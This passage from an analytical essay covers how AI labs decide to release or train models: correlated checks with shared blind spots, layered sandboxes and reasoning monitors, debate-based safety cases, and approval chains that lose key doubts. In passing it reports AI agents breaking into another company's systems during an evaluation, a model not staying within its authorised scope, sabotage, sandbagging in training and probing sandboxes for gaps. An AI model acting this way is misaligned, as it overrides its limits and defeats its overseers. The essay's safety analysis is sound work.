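| One check passes the model | 0.976 |
| Five independent checks pass it | More than 0.99999 |
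| Five checks with the shared blind spot pass it | 0.988 |

If the decision threshold is 0.99, as it was for Ruth and the other overseers, the laboratory should release the model only if the checks are independent. Even a one in ten chance of a blind spot is enough to worry about, because it raises the probability that all five checks miss a flaw to about 0.005, which is 500 times the figure for independent checks.

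Testing each check separately would not reveal the problem, since each could be perfectly calibrated about its own verdicts even if all five share the blind spot. Researchers would have to plant flaws and count how often all five checks miss the same one. With 100 planted flaws, they should expect about five such cases if the blind spot exists and almost certainly none if the errors are independent. This works only if some of the planted flaws fall in the blind spot. If the laboratory asks the same AI model to invent the flaws, it may leave out the kind that the checks miss.

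Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods such as Bayesian networks to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. These should help with known connections, such as a technique shared by two papers, but they can't capture connections nobody has thought of.

The same reasoning applies to safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes using several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. A sandbox, which restricts what a model can reach, and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning will probably fail for different reasons, so having both helps a great deal. Adding a second monitor based on the same model as the first may help much less.

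### Safety cases and tolerance of error

Writing a *safety case* can make such assumptions visible. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries in which failures can kill people have used them for years. A safety case breaks the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so that readers can see which claims are weakest.

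Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Developers would train the agent through debate. The safety case depends on four claims: that the agent has learned to debate well, that agents that debate well are mostly honest, that this agent will not become much less honest in use, and that the setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

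The claim about tolerance concerns the agent's surroundings as much as the agent. Buhl and colleagues imagine the agent working for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a datacentre with no outside connection. It sends back a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. To be cautious, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as it could, and ask how many bad actions the agent would need to take to sabotage the research.

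The same error rate can be acceptable in one setting and disastrous in another, depending on how many bad actions sabotage requires. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, and each action independently has a 1% chance of being bad. A run will contain about ten bad actions on average. If sabotage requires 30, the chance that it succeeds in a given run is less than one in a million, but if it requires only one, it is almost certain to succeed.

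The distribution of errors also matters. If the agent behaves perfectly in nine runs out of ten and takes 100 bad actions in the tenth, its average error rate is still 1%, but it can sabotage one run in ten. Buhl and colleagues propose to keep training the agent while it is in use, partly to stop its error rate from rising.

A safety case like this has to include the stakes as a premise, which other people can dispute. A board that doubts that the datacentre is isolated could reject the safety case without questioning the evidence about the agent's honesty.

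Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong safety case of this kind with current techniques. Their argument fails by definition where a few errors could do great harm, which they expect to be true of the most dangerous systems. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent isn't holding back during training. Three of the four authors later argued with Bowkis that existing debate methods can't properly combine correlated evidence.

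### Decisions to wait

OpenAI wants developers to make this kind of argument during training as well. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which one of the most advanced models learns from rewards for its actions. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The requirement would start this early because models can do harm before release. That July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation.

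According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover this stage of training but not deployment inside or outside the company. They recommend live monitoring that can pause a run automatically and tamper-proof records of what agents do. They also recommend that AI agents help clean up training data and that versions of the models being trained look for gaps in the sandboxes. Some of the evidence in these safety cases would therefore come from AI. If a model fails to break out of a sandbox, the sandbox may be secure, or the model may have missed a gap that a later version will find.

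OpenAI had already kept its largest planned training run on hold in August to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It restarted the run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI confirmed in November that it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

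A laboratory can hold a model back just because it lacks enough evidence that releasing it would be safe, even if it doesn't believe the model would cause harm. Alonso's evidence condition for relying on the model's safety would be far too permissive here, because a laboratory could meet it just by lacking sufficient evidence that the model was unsafe. When a mistake could be catastrophic, the decision depends almost entirely on Alonso's other requirement, that the laboratory have good reasons to think relying on the model's safety will serve its ends.

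OpenAI's November account describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before outsiders get access. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of 1 December, says the company's leaders also propose requiring every developer to prove that it has adequate safeguards whenever its models are about to pass an agreed level of capability. A developer could not meet this requirement just by reporting that it had found no evidence of danger.

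OpenAI would base the levels partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But outsiders can't verify the perplexity figures OpenAI has published, so regulators and competitors would have to rely on a measurement they couldn't check. OpenAI's chief scientist also acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories.

InfoCom also reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, and that the company said the decision was unrelated to safety incidents. So a delay, like a precautionary safeguard, is not good evidence that a laboratory has found something wrong with a model.

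### Who relies when several people pass on a judgement

Several groups usually take part in these decisions. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leaders and a committee of the board, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). Anthropic can refer high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board.

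*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) explains how a chain of summaries and approvals can produce a bad decision without anyone making an obvious mistake. An analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive approves the recommendation. An important assumption or doubt may disappear along the way, a loss Hill calls *qualification attrition*. The result is a *formation–authorisation gap*, the difference between the grounds the executive needs for the decision and those she can see and question. Shorter documents aren't necessarily worse, since a long report can bury a crucial doubt that a one-page briefing would keep. The theory is conceptual, and Hill has not tested how often such losses occur.

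One missing qualification can matter a lot, as in the case of the five checks. Suppose the staff write that the model passed all five checks but that the checks may share a blind spot. The board's briefing says only that the model passed five checks, each 90% reliable. A director multiplies the five error rates, concludes that the checks would miss a serious flaw once in 100,000 cases, and votes for release. Her confidence is reasonable given what she has read, and nobody has told her anything false.

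In this example, the staff rely on the checks, the executives rely on the staff's assessment, and the directors rely on the briefing. If the briefing didn't mention the checks, the directors would be exposed to the checks' errors without relying on the checks, like the engineer whose software hid the rejected changes. The laboratory as a whole relies on the checks if its staff and directors plan on the basis that the results are right. A good sign of this is that the laboratory would have held the model back without the checks.

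Each group may also rely on the others to catch mistakes, so three stages of review may provide little more protection than one. For example, the staff may pass on a doubtful result because they expect the executives to examine it, and the executives may approve it because they assume the staff already have.

An auditor would need more than a list of approvals to find out who had relied on what. OpenAI's September announcement about Astra states the premise for the release and gives much of the evidence, but it gives no figure for the probability that the safeguards will fail or for the harm if they do. The table shows what a fuller record might contain for the invented laboratory with five checks.

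| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The premise and what it is for | The model has no serious flaw; for release to 1,000 business customers until 1 March |
| What is at stake | A wrong release loses 99 times what a right one gains, so the threshold is 0.99 |
| Evidence from AI | Five checks, all based on the same model |
| What the laboratory would do without it | Hold the model back |
| Each member's credence before the discussion | 0.97, 0.98, 0.995, 0.995 and 0.999 |
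| The vote | Four for release, one against |
| Unresolved doubts | The checks may share a blind spot |
| What would reopen the decision | Any serious flaw in use, or a planted flaw that all five checks miss |

Four members voted to release the model, but only three had credences above the 0.99 threshold before the discussion. An auditor would need both records to see that at least one member voted for release despite a credence below the threshold, and could then ask that member why. She may have heard a good argument in the meeting, thought a wrong release less harmful than the laboratory did, or assumed that her colleagues had looked at the evidence more closely than she had.

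A record of members' credences would be less useful if members adjusted them to fit their votes, which they might do if they expected to be blamed for a bad release. The laboratory could reduce this temptation by collecting the credences before the meeting and keeping them sealed until after the vote.
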